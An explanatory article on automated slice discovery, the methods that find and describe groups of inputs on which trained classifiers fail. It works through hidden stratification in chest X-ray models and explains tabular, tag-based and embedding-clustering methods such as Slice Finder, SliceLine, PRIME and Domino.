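# Automated slice discovery: finding and describing the inputs on which a trained model fails

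## What an error slice is and why average accuracy hides it

A *slice* is a group of inputs that share some attribute. Automated slice discovery is a family of machine learning techniques for finding the slices on which a trained model makes unusually many mistakes, without anyone having to guess in advance where to look. Many of these techniques also describe the slices in words. A trained model is a program whose internal numbers an algorithm has adjusted, using many labelled examples, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Developers tend to judge such a model by a single number, its average accuracy on a test set, which can be high even when the model repeatedly fails on one kind of input, such as photos of racing cars or speech in one dialect.

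### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Papers on slice discovery often cite a case from radiology. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which can kill within hours if untreated. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain in the image. The group then labeled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained and scored the classifier on each kind separately.

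Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored a pneumothorax classifier by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 over all pneumothoraces, but 0.94 on cases with a chest drain and 0.77 on cases without one. The overall figure mostly reflected the drained cases because they made up 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set. Doctors have already diagnosed and treated patients who have a drain, so the classifier did best on the people who needed it least. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the general problem *hidden stratification*. A label such as "pneumothorax" lumps together unlabeled subsets, and a model can do well on some of them and badly on others.

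The difference in AUC doesn't by itself show that the classifier was responding to the drain, since drained cases might simply be easier to see, but later work strongly supports that explanation. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on two public datasets and found that the model's confidence in a pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present, whether or not the lung had collapsed. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) used 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital, where 75% of patients with a collapse on one side had a chest drain, against 13% of patients without a collapse. One of their algorithms could not distinguish collapsed lungs without drains from uncollapsed lungs with them. An improved version, trained on positive images in which experts had traced the edge of the collapsed lung, still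 scored higher on cases with drains (0.89 against 0.83), but the gap was much smaller than its predecessor's (0.77 against 0.60).

The 80% figure is less certain than the others. Olesen and colleagues used later annotations of the same public collection, in which 49.5% of male and 42.8% of female pneumothorax cases had drains, and they note that the studies disagree. The measured size of a hidden group can depend on who labelled the data.

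The same study also shows how an unrecorded attribute can sit underneath a recorded one. Earlier researchers had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women, and could not say why. Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of drains between the sexes in the test set, and the significant difference disappeared. (A non-significant difference isn't proof of no difference, and they claim only that drains account for a large part of the gap.)

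Hospitals record sex and age, so those are the groups that auditors check. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that slicing by recorded attributes misses failures linked to anything that was not recorded. A failure on a labelled group is much easier to catch. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, put 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to five models that take images and text. The best overall, MedGemma, answered 70% correctly and detected 95% of the cases of atelectasis, a different lung finding, but only 38% of the pneumothoraces. Two other models detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces, but their results are less instructive because they scored only 52 or 53% overall, where random guessing would score 50%. Reporting results by diagnosis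 is enough to expose all these failures because the dataset names the diagnosis, whereas the missing drains were found because a radiologist happened to notice them. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, similarly reports that subgroup failures in that field often emerge only when someone breaks the results down by tumour grade, stage or scanner.

### The slice discovery problem

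*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the problem of finding slices. A method takes a trained model and a set of labelled examples and returns a set of slices, each of them a rule that determines whether any given example belongs to the group. The method succeeds if, for every true slice on which the model does worse, at least one rule picks out mostly members of that slice.

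The labelled examples should be *held-out data*, meaning examples not used in training. A model can fit its training examples so closely that its few remaining errors on them are of little use for predicting how it will behave on new inputs.

The model must underperform on a returned slice, and the slice must be *coherent*, meaning that its members share one concept that a person can recognise. Underperformance alone is trivial to achieve, because the model's accuracy on the set of all its mistakes is zero. But a person may not be able to tell what the members of that set have in common. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues ran a popular image classifier on 50,000 photos to see how well it picked out cars. Its AUC was 0.9977, and it made 155 errors. It is hard to see a pattern by scrolling through those 155 photos, but a slice discovery method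 found that the classifier tends to miss photos taken from inside a car. Coherence alone isn't enough either, since the model may do well on a coherent group such as "photos of red cars".

There is some direct evidence that a model's errors cluster in groups that people recognise. In the longer version of the hidden stratification paper, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 60,000 images in 20 broad classes, each containing five subclasses. The network never received the subclass labels. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 points lower than on its broad class. When the researchers shuffled the subclass labels, so that each "subclass" became an arbitrary set of images, the variance between groups shrank by 66% on average, so most of the variation followed the meaningful subclasses. However, the benchmark's makers had defined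 those subclasses beforehand, and a model's errors may also cluster in groups that nobody has a word for.

To group inputs that no one has labelled, a method needs some measure of how similar they are. Many methods use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to an input so that similar inputs lie close together. These embeddings can come from the model under test or from another network. A common choice is CLIP, which places images and text in one shared embedding space. The phrase "a street in the snow" lands near pictures of snowy streets, so a method can compare a group of pictures with candidate descriptions and pick the nearest. Algorithms can look for slices in such a space or in recorded attributes.

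An *error slice* is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than on comparable inputs overall. Some papers call it a "blindspot". A *hypothesis* describes in words a group on which someone believes the model underperforms, and that belief may be wrong.

### The performance gap

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measure underperformance with a simple difference. Write *f* for the model, *D* for the set of all comparable inputs and Φ for the members of *D* that belong to the slice. Then

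$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\;-\;\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \Phi}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the model's answer for input *x* matches the label *y* and 0 when it doesn't, so the expression equals accuracy on all of *D* minus accuracy on the slice. A hypothesis counts as correct when this gap exceeds a threshold the user picks, such as 0.2. The slice should be judged against comparable inputs, so Johnson and colleagues take *D* to be all the images of one class and compare stop signs in snow with other stop signs.

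Suppose a model classifies 2,000 held-out photos and gets 1,900 right, an accuracy of 95%. It gets 30 of the 100 photos taken in snow wrong, so its accuracy in snow is 70%, and the performance gap is 95 − 70 = 25 points. It gets 70 of the other 1,900 photos wrong, so its accuracy outside snow is about 96.3%.

If the model got every snow photo right and its results on the other photos stayed the same, its overall accuracy would be 96.5%. If it got every snow photo wrong, its overall accuracy would be 91.5%. The difference is five points because snow photos make up 5% of the data. A slice can never move the average by more than its share of the data, so the average is least sensitive to small groups. That share can also change. In a town where half of the photos have snow in them, the same model would be right about 83% of the time.

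The snow slice contains 30 of the model's 100 errors, so its *error coverage*, the share of all errors that fall inside the slice, is 30%. Fixing all 30 would still leave 70 errors to explain.

The gap can be measured against overall performance or, as Eyuboglu and colleagues do, against performance on the inputs outside the slice. The choice hardly matters for a small slice such as snow, where the gap is 25 points by the first measure and 26.3 by the second. It does matter for the X-rays, where the AUC for undrained cases is 0.10 below the overall AUC and 0.17 below the AUC for drained cases.

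Whether a gap matters depends on what the model is for. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* notes that, for the car classifier, a self-driving company may not care about photos of car interiors, while a broadcaster that shows Formula 1 would care a great deal about racing cars.

### Why a model fails on one group

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed reported cases and sorted the causes into rare groups, spurious correlations and wrong labels.

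A model can neglect a rare group because training reduces average error over the training examples, and a group that makes up 1% of those examples contributes little to the average. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by deleting three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training set. Accuracy on dolphins dropped from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the broad class of marine mammals dropped by only 4 points. For mountains, accuracy dropped by 19 points on the subclass and 5 on the broad class. The survey by Eyuboglu and colleagues describes a real-world case in speech recognition, where commercial-style recognisers do worse on African American speakers, who are scarce in the training recordings.

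A spurious correlation is an attribute that goes along with the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Drains in chest X-rays are one example. Ink on skin photos is another, because dermatologists mark suspicious moles before photographing them, and melanoma detectors trained on such photos do worse on unmarked lesions. Such a correlation produces errors both when the answer occurs without the attribute and when the attribute occurs without the answer. The X-ray model misses collapsed lungs without drains and is prone to false alarms on healthy lungs with them. Eyuboglu and colleagues deliberately created such a correlation by choosing celebrity photos in which neckties and eyeglasses mostly occurred together. The model they trained to detect neckties correctly rejected 99.1% of the people without a tie, but only 51.9% of the tieless people in glasses.

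Wrong labels hurt a model's performance on a group when they are concentrated in that group. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, adding random noise to the labels of only the mountain pictures lowered the score on that subclass by 17 points, while the same treatment lowered the score on dolphins by only 5. In a public set of bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, the original labels marked as abnormal only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease, compared with 92% of those with fractures. The model's AUC was 0.76 on the degenerative cases and 0.91 overall. Wrong test labels may account for part of a gap like this, because a correct answer counts as an error when the held-out label is wrong. For example, several of the 155 supposed mistakes about cars were pictures of cars labelled as something else.

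Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that some groups are hard to see. For example, a strong detector caught 90% of subtle hip fractures, compared with 98% of fractures overall, though there were only 38 subtle cases, so it missed about four of them.

The right fix for a slice depends on why the model fails on it. More photos of snow would help a model that has seen too few of them, but wouldn't correct mislabelled ones. A slice is just a set of pictures with a low score, so you can't identify the cause from the slice alone.

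### How slice discovery can go wrong

The simplest failure is that the method misses the slice. The 30 snow errors stay scattered among the other 70, and the developer may trust the model more than before because the tool found nothing alarming. Eyuboglu and colleagues raise this worry about their own method, which missed more than 60% of the slices in their tests.

A method can also find a group that nobody can describe. Some of the groups Domino returned for the car classifier had nothing visible in common. In other groups, the common factor may be real but invisible, such as a trait of the scanner. Olesen and colleagues caution that although drains and ECG cables are visible in an X-ray, other troublesome features may not be.

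The description of a slice can also be wrong. Suppose a method returns a set of misclassified photos, most of them snowy, and a person writes "the model fails in snow", but the model does as well on a fresh batch of snowy photos as it does elsewhere. Perhaps the real problem was low light or glare. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company testing a self-driving car that acts on such a mistake by delaying its launch in snowy regions or sending crews out to collect snow data. The effort goes to a problem that doesn't exist, or even makes the model worse on other groups.

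## Searching combinations of named attributes

If every input has named attributes, a program can look for error slices by trying attribute values, alone and in combination, and scoring the model on each resulting group. This approach suits tables best, since their columns are the attributes. For photos, a method must first produce the attributes.

### Tables

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool for tabular data. The main example is a classifier that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The records cover 30,000 people, with columns such as sex, education and occupation. A slice is all the rows that share a column value, such as "education = doctorate", or several values at once. Slice Finder groups the values in numeric columns such as age into ranges, because otherwise each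 exact number would form its own tiny slice.

The tool measures performance by log loss, which is 0 for a perfect classifier and 0.693 for one that always gives both answers equal odds. The classifier's loss was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates. To judge how large such a difference is, Slice Finder computes an *effect size*:

$$\phi=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\bigl(\psi(S)-\psi(S')\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

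Here ψ(*S*) is the average loss on the slice, ψ(*S*′) is the average loss on everyone outside it, and σ² is the variance of the individual losses in each group. An effect size of 1 means the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. People in professional occupations had a higher loss than men (0.45 against 0.41) but a smaller effect size (0.18 against 0.28). Men are compared with women, on whom the classifier did very well, while professionals are compared with everyone in other occupations, whose loss averages about 0.33.

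Slice Finder reports a slice if its effect size reaches a threshold the user sets and the difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of slices tested. It scores all the single-value slices first. It doesn't subdivide the ones that qualify, since any part of them would be smaller and need a longer description. It adds one more value to each slice that doesn't qualify, scores the results, and repeats these steps until it has as many slices as the user asked for. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, "doctorate" qualifies with an effect size of 0.33, so the tool never scores "doctorate and male".

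The tool's top five slices of the census data were easy to read: married people, husbands, wives, and two groups that each shared a particular capital gain. The 12,463 husbands and 1,406 wives add up to almost all of the 14,065 married people, so together they must be nearly the same people as the married slice. When two columns record the same fact, the tool counts it twice.

Chung and colleagues also planted slices by picking random column values and flipping half the labels in the matching rows. The level-by-level search recovered the planted slices more accurately than a decision tree did, because a tree divides the data into non-overlapping groups. Clustering similar rows without regard to column names did much worse. On the real data, the clusters had average effect sizes of around zero, so most weren't error slices.

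Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that a search which stops at the first qualifying slice can hide a narrower one with far more errors. Their method, also called SliceLine, gives every slice a score that trades error rate against size:

$$\mathrm{score}(S)=\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right)$$

The first fraction is the slice's error rate divided by the overall error rate, *n* is the number of examples, and |*S*| is the size of the slice. The user picks α, between 0 and 1, to set how much the error rate matters. The snow slice from the earlier example has an error rate six times the overall rate of 5%, but it holds only a twentieth of the 2,000 photos. At α = 0.5 its score is −7, so SliceLine would not return it, because it returns only slices with positive scores. At α = 0.95, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments,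 its score is 3.8.

### Why the search can finish

An exhaustive search is possible because adding an attribute to a slice never makes it larger. Every photo in "snow and night" is also in "snow", so if "snow" holds too few photos to be worth reporting, the program can skip every combination that contains it. It can't skip them just because the model does well on "snow", since the model may still do badly on the few snow photos taken at night.

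SliceLine avoids part of this difficulty by counting errors, since the number of errors cannot rise as a slice narrows. Suppose a slice contains 60 of the same 2,000 photos, and the model gets three of them wrong. Any narrower version has at most three errors, and it must contain at least 32 photos (the default minimum is 32 or 1% of the data, whichever is larger). At α = 0.95, no slice within those limits has a positive score, so the program can skip every narrower version without looking at another photo.

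Sagadeeva and Boehm ran SliceLine on an advertising dataset with 192 million rows and 75.6 million distinct column values, of which only 209 met the minimum size. SliceLine searched combinations of up to six values in under 45 minutes on a cluster of machines. The minimum size makes this speed possible, but the default setting excludes any group smaller than 1.9 million rows. Correlated columns make the search harder because combinations of their values still cover many rows. On three other datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four values. *AutoSlicer* (2022), another tool for tables, combines the two shortcuts, skipping subsets of slices that are too small or already reported.

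A small example shows why a minimum size is necessary even when computing time is no obstacle. Suppose someone has tagged 2,000 photos with ten attributes, such as weather, time of day and camera angle, and each attribute has four possible values. The number of slices that fix one to three attributes is

$$\binom{10}{1}4+\binom{10}{2}4^2+\binom{10}{3}4^3=40+720+7{,}680=8{,}440$$

If the values are evenly spread and the model gets 5% of the photos wrong, the slices look like this:

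| Attributes fixed | Slices | Photos per slice | Errors per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 500 | 25 |
| 2 | 720 | 125 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 31 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 8 | 0.4 |

A computer can score all of these slices in moments, but most of the scores mean little. A typical three-attribute slice has one or two errors, and one more would raise its error rate by about three points. Even if errors fell at random, about 500 of the 7,680 three-attribute slices would contain four or more, which is over twice the average rate. Each added attribute increases the number of possible slices and leaves fewer examples in each, so these searches rarely combine more than three or four attributes.

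### Producing attributes for photos

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, use the name "tag-then-slice" for methods that label every photo with attributes and then search the resulting table. Two of them had worked on an earlier system, HiBug. By their account, it asked the language model GPT for attributes in very general terms and reported only slices that fixed a single attribute. Its tags also overlapped. For example, the values for "age" included "young", "teens" and "12", so photos of similar people could end up in different slices.

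HiBug2 first asks GPT for attributes of the main object, of the background, and of the image as a whole, such as its sharpness. It shows GPT pairs of images from the dataset and asks how they differ. It also asks what might make the task hard, for example what could cause two similar classes to be confused. GPT then writes a fixed list of tags for each attribute, looks through a sample of the images, and adds any tags that are missing. Some attributes get a "not visible" tag for images to which they don't apply.

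Next, GPT's image-reading version assigns every photo one tag per attribute. This takes over 95% of the running time, about half an hour for 10,000 photos with 50 parallel requests. The search then works much as it does for tables. HiBug2 drops slices with fewer than ten photos and builds longer combinations only from the rest. For slices that fix four attributes, this was about 510 times faster than trying every combination. Finally, HiBug2 removes any slice on which the model being tested does better than on the broader slice it came from, because the extra tag doesn't help explain the errors.

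*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) gets its attributes from a ready-made tagging model, the Recognize Anything Model, rather than from a language model. The tagging model lists what it recognises in each photo, such as "grass", "white" or "zoo". For each class, PRIME drops the rare tags, keeps about 100, and tests every combination of up to four, roughly four million per class. It reports a combination when enough photos have all of the tags and the accuracy of the model under test is well below its accuracy on the class. To keep descriptions short, it also requires that dropping any one tag raise the accuracy by at least 10 points for a pair, 5 for a triple and 2.5 for a set of four.

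### What the image searches found

Rezaei and colleagues ran PRIME on a classifier for 17 kinds of animal, with 88,400 photos. They required each slice to have at least 30 photos and an accuracy 30 points below that of its class. PRIME found 132 slices in under five minutes. The classifier recognised 82% of foxes, but only 48% of those standing in dry grass.

PRIME selects combinations for their low accuracy, so their accuracy on the photos it searched will look worse than it really is. Rezaei and colleagues therefore measured accuracy again on photos not used in the search. The classifier got 86% of the apes right in the original photos. On the new photos, it got 69 to 73% right when the photo had any one of the tags "hang", "branch" and "black", 55 to 56% with any two, and 41% with all three. Across the animal classes, accuracy dropped by an average of 27 points for photos with three tags,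 17 for photos with two, and 8 for photos with one. This is good evidence that some failures depend on combinations of attributes, and that a search over single attributes would understate them.

Chen and colleagues tested HiBug2 on three tasks. For classification, they used 850 photos of each of five classes of bear, including teddy bears, and counted a slice as an error slice if its accuracy was at least 20 points below the overall accuracy. Among slices with three attributes, they found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, a small network, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. CLIP and BLIP both handle images and text. BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the photo included something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

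These counts overstate the number of separate faults. If ResNet18 was right on about 78% of these photos, as it was on the researchers' test set, it made fewer than a thousand errors, so there were more error slices than errors. The slices overlap heavily. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 20 photos of white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy rose slightly on slices that shared only one of those two tags. Some of the slices are probably flukes. At 78% accuracy, a slice of ten photos counts as an error slice if it has at least five errors, which happens by luck in about one in 20 such slices.

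Another of their results is harder to attribute to chance. They took the worst 10% of slices for each of four object detectors and found that the lists overlapped by 86% on average, compared with only 31% for the three bear classifiers. They suggest that the detectors share failures because some scenes are hard for any detector, whereas the classifiers' failures depend more on what each saw in training. This is plausible, but the classifiers were also less alike than the detectors. ResNet18 was trained on photos of these bears, while CLIP and BLIP matched each photo to a class name without any such training.

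### When the tags are wrong

Tagging models make mistakes, and a wrong tag puts a photo in the wrong slice. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little because a few misplaced photos don't change a slice's average performance, but they don't report measuring the effect. Rezaei and colleagues had people check a small sample of the tags and found that the tagger did well on the animal photos.

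Random tagging errors mostly hide real slices, and they do more damage the more attributes a slice fixes. Suppose a tagger is right 90% of the time on each attribute, and its mistakes are random. All three tags are then right for only 73% of photos (0.9³), so about 8 of the 31 photos in a typical three-attribute slice don't belong there. If the model gets 30% of the true members wrong and 5% of the photos that don't belong, the measured error rate is about 23%. The measured gap is then 18 points instead of 25, so a search with a 20-point threshold misses the slice.

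Systematic tagging mistakes can make a description wrong. If a tagger labels sand as snow, a failure on beaches would be reported as a failure in snow. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to the whole approach on similar grounds, because the tagger is a separate model with its own biases and its tags may not match anything the tested model uses to make decisions. A description can be wrong even when every tag is correct. Using PRIME, Rezaei and colleagues found that the fox classifier was right on only 35% of photos tagged "zoo" and "white". The white thing might be the fox or something behind it, so they list the tags instead of turning them into a sentence about white foxes.

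### Failures outside the vocabulary

The search can only describe slices using the attributes it is given. The credit card data that Chung and colleagues used had anonymised columns, so Slice Finder reported slices such as a range of values of "V14", from which a fraud investigator can learn very little. A missing column can also make a description misleading. If a hospital's table lists sex but not chest drains, a search would describe the pneumothorax classifier's performance gap between men and women only in terms of sex, although Olesen and colleagues traced much of it to drains.

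Letting a model propose the attributes makes the vocabulary bigger, but someone still has to judge whether it is big enough. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compiled 758 things and 437 attributes for testing image generators and checked the list against four sets of captions and prompts. The list covered 88 to 92% of the things mentioned and 91 to 96% of the attributes. It was built partly from two of the four sets, which inflates the result, although coverage of the other two was similar. Such a check also covers only what people thought to write down, so it can't count failures that depend on, say, a texture with no common name.

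HiBug2 can predict failures on some combinations that are missing from the photos it searched. It takes a known error slice, replaces one tag with the most similar tag of the same attribute, and predicts that the model will fail on the new combination too. Performance on the predicted slices was lower than overall performance by 7.6% for bear classification and by 64.6% for object detection. Because the new combinations reuse existing tags, they cannot include an attribute that GPT never proposed.

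Adding attributes makes gaps in the vocabulary less likely but the search harder. Going from 10 to 20 attributes, with four values each, raises the number of slices that fix one to three attributes from 8,440 to 76,080. Each three-attribute slice still holds only about 31 of the 2,000 photos.

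## Clustering errors in an embedding space

Clustering methods work from embeddings and need no tags. They assume that if a model fails on one kind of photo, its mistakes will be close together in the embedding space, even if nobody has a name for that kind. A clustering method computes an embedding for every held-out photo, looks for regions where errors are common, and returns the photos in them. Someone still has to work out what those photos have in common.

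*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compares these methods by which embedding they use, whether they reduce its dimensions, and what shape a slice may take. The embedding determines which photos count as similar. It usually describes each photo with hundreds of numbers, or dimensions, and clusters are generally easier to find when there are fewer. The allowed shape limits what a method can return, so a method that looks for round clouds of points will tend to miss a slice that forms a long, thin band.

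| Method | Embedding | Dimensions after reduction | Shape of a slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | the tested classifier's own | at most 2 (UMAP) | Gaussian cloud |
| Spotlight | the tested classifier's own | no reduction | Gaussian cloud |
| Barlow | that of a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to images | no reduction | box cut out by a decision tree |
| Domino | CLIP | 128 (PCA) | Gaussian cloud |
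| PlaneSpot | the tested classifier's own | 2 (scvis) | Gaussian cloud |

A Gaussian distribution is densest at its centre and thins out in every direction. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while UMAP and scvis compute a new layout that keeps neighbouring points together.

### Clusters in the classifier's own embedding

A neural network's penultimate layer turns a photo into a list of numbers, and the network's answer depends only on that list. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) use this fact in *No Subclass Left Behind* to explain why the list should contain information about the model's error slices. If photos of cars with and without snow had the same distribution of values there, the network would make mistakes on both equally often. If it does worse on the snowy ones, more of them must lie on the wrong side of the boundary between its answers. The wider the performance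 gap, the easier it must be to tell the two groups apart by these numbers.

This does not guarantee that a slice forms its own cluster. Suppose the 2,000 photos from the earlier example all show cars, so the model's 100 errors are the photos on the wrong side of the decision boundary. That side holds 30% of the snowy photos and under 4% of the others, so the two groups do differ in the embedding space. But only 30 of the 100 photos there are snowy, and the argument gives no reason to expect them to be separate from the other 70.

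Sohoni and colleagues built GEORGE on this idea. For each class, it reduces the embeddings with UMAP and clusters them. It can instead group photos by their position relative to the decision boundary. Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, which is a serious fault because rare groups often have low accuracy. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out the spurious ones. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

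Sohoni and colleagues then retrained each classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster. Across four image classification tasks, this cut the error rate on the worst true subclass by 22% on average. The same training with the true subclass labels cut it by 51%, so more than half of the possible gain was lost by using imperfect clusters. Plumb and colleagues point out that in some clusters from two of the datasets, as few as one image in seven belonged to the true error slice.

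Spotlight places one round Gaussian cloud in the embedding space instead of sorting the photos into clusters. It weights each photo by how close it lies to the cloud's centre, then moves and resizes the cloud to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. Without a limit, the cloud would shrink onto a few badly misclassified photos, so the user sets a minimum size, such as 2% of the data. Plumb and colleagues tested several minimum sizes on computer-drawn pictures of shapes, using classifiers with *planted failures*, which are error slices they had built in so that they knew the right answer. Spotlight's *discovery rate*, the share of the true error slices that it found, was 88% with a minimum of 1% or 2% of the data, but about half that with 0.5% or 4%.

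Barlow's decision tree repeatedly splits the photos by whether one coordinate of the embedding is above or below a threshold. The resulting rules look like those of an attribute search, but use unnamed coordinates instead of named attributes. A tree with three levels found 7% of the planted slices, and one with eleven levels found 48%. Plumb and colleagues doubt that such trees are promising, because the slices Barlow missed were often scattered among groups full of unrelated photos.

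### Domino's mixture model

None of these three methods distinguishes between kinds of error within its clusters. One simple remedy is to append the loss to the embedding before clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the loss is only one number among many and has little effect on the clusters. Domino instead groups photos by their appearance and the model's predictions at the same time.

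It does so by fitting a *mixture model*, a simplified story of how the data came about. In the story, each photo belongs to one of 25 slices. Slice *j* comes up with probability π<sub>*j*</sub>. Once the slice is fixed, three independent draws follow:

- an embedding *z*, from a Gaussian cloud with centre μ<sub>*j*</sub> and spread Σ<sub>*j*</sub>;
- a true label *y*, where each label has probability *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*y*);
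- a prediction *ŷ* by the tested model, where each prediction has probability *p̂*<sub>*j*</sub>(*ŷ*).

A slice of snowy cars that the model misses would have its centre among snowy pictures, a high probability for the label "car", and a high probability for the prediction "not a car". Domino looks for the values of all these quantities that make the held-out data as likely as possible, which means maximising the log-likelihood

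$$\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{25}\pi_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\;\hat p_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ sets the weight of the label and the prediction relative to the embedding. At γ = 0, Domino clusters by the embedding alone. Higher values favour slices with one consistent type of mistake, but may make them less coherent.

There is no direct formula for the best values. Estimating a slice's centre requires knowing which photos belong to it, and assigning the photos requires knowing the centres. Domino uses *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between the two. The assignment step computes the share of photo *i* that belongs to slice *j*:

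$$Q_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,\bigl[p_j(y_i)\,\hat p_j(\hat y_i)\bigr]^{\gamma}}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,\bigl[p_l(y_i)\,\hat p_l(\hat y_i)\bigr]^{\gamma}}$$

The update step then re-estimates every slice, weighting each photo by its share in that slice. The new centre is the weighted average of the embeddings, and the new *p̂*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weighted fraction of photos that received each prediction. Repeating the two steps never lowers the log-likelihood, so the algorithm continues until the log-likelihood stops rising.

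For example, a misclassified photo of a car might lie midway between two slices that are equally common and equally spread out. Both slices contain only cars, so neither position nor label favours one over the other. If the model is wrong on 10% of one slice and 80% of the other, the photo's share in the low-error slice is 0.1<sup>γ</sup> / (0.1<sup>γ</sup> + 0.8<sup>γ</sup>).

| γ | Share in the low-error slice | Share in the high-error slice |
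|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 11% | 89% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

In the update step, most of this error counts towards the high-error slice. This raises the slice's estimated error probability, so the slice takes a larger share of nearby errors in the next round.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, at which the low-error slice would keep about a billionth of the photo. The embedding can offset this because it has 128 coordinates, and small differences along each of them add up. If the photo were at the exact centre of the low-error slice, and so 0.57 standard deviations from the centre of the other slice along each coordinate, the two slices would share it equally even at γ = 10.

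The result of such a fit depends on where it starts. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started from ordinary clusters of embeddings, the slices mixed errors with correct answers. So they start each slice from one cell of the *confusion matrix*, the table that counts every combination of true label and prediction. For a car detector, one cell holds the missed cars and another the false alarms. After the fit, many of the 25 slices contain mostly correct answers, so Domino returns only the slices whose predictions differ most from their labels, measured by the sum of |*p̂*<sub>*j*</sub> − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>| over the classes. This measure relies on each slice having one type of error. A slice that was half missed cars and half false alarms would score zero, because the overall proportions of labels and predictions would match.

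Grouping by error can make a model look worse on a kind of input than it is. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that gets 90% of the photos of zebras with people right. A method that returned only the wrong 10% would make its accuracy on such photos look like zero. The higher γ is, the more Domino's slices are made up of errors. On the drawn shapes, Domino's discovery rate was 48% at γ = 5, 72% at 10, 70% at 15 and 60% at 20. Without planted failures to test against, users have to judge for themselves how to set γ. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest lowering it when slices look incoherent and raising it when the model does well on them.

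### CLIP or the classifier's own embedding

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested the embedding and the clustering step separately, using three kinds of planted failures: rare groups, spurious correlations and wrong labels. They scored each run by *precision-at-10*, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the true error slice.

In one set of runs, the researchers kept the mixture model and changed the embedding. With trained classifiers on everyday photos and faces, the classifier's own embedding, which GEORGE and Spotlight both use, did nearly 15 points worse than CLIP. CLIP did no better than BiT, a network pretrained on images alone, so the advantage there seems to have come from broad training on many kinds of picture, with or without text. When the researchers replaced the trained classifiers with simulated predictions, whose errors outside the planted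 slice were random, CLIP did 9 points better than BiT. A trained classifier may have genuine error slices that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them, which could hide a difference between embeddings.

The classifier's own embedding came much closer to matching CLIP on spurious correlations, and on chest X-rays it was competitive with embeddings trained on X-rays and their reports. This makes sense because a classifier that uses eyeglasses as evidence of a necktie has to represent eyeglasses in its embedding, but it may never have learned to represent a rare group.

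In other runs, every method received the same CLIP embeddings and only the clustering differed. On rare groups and wrong labels, Domino's mixture model reached a precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice GEORGE's. On spurious correlations, it did worse than a baseline that splits the data by the cells of the confusion matrix without using the embeddings. The necktie detector shows how this baseline can work. It raised so many false alarms on people in glasses that the group of all its false alarms contains far more glasses than usual. When a strong spurious correlation is the likely cause of the errors, a developer can try this split first.

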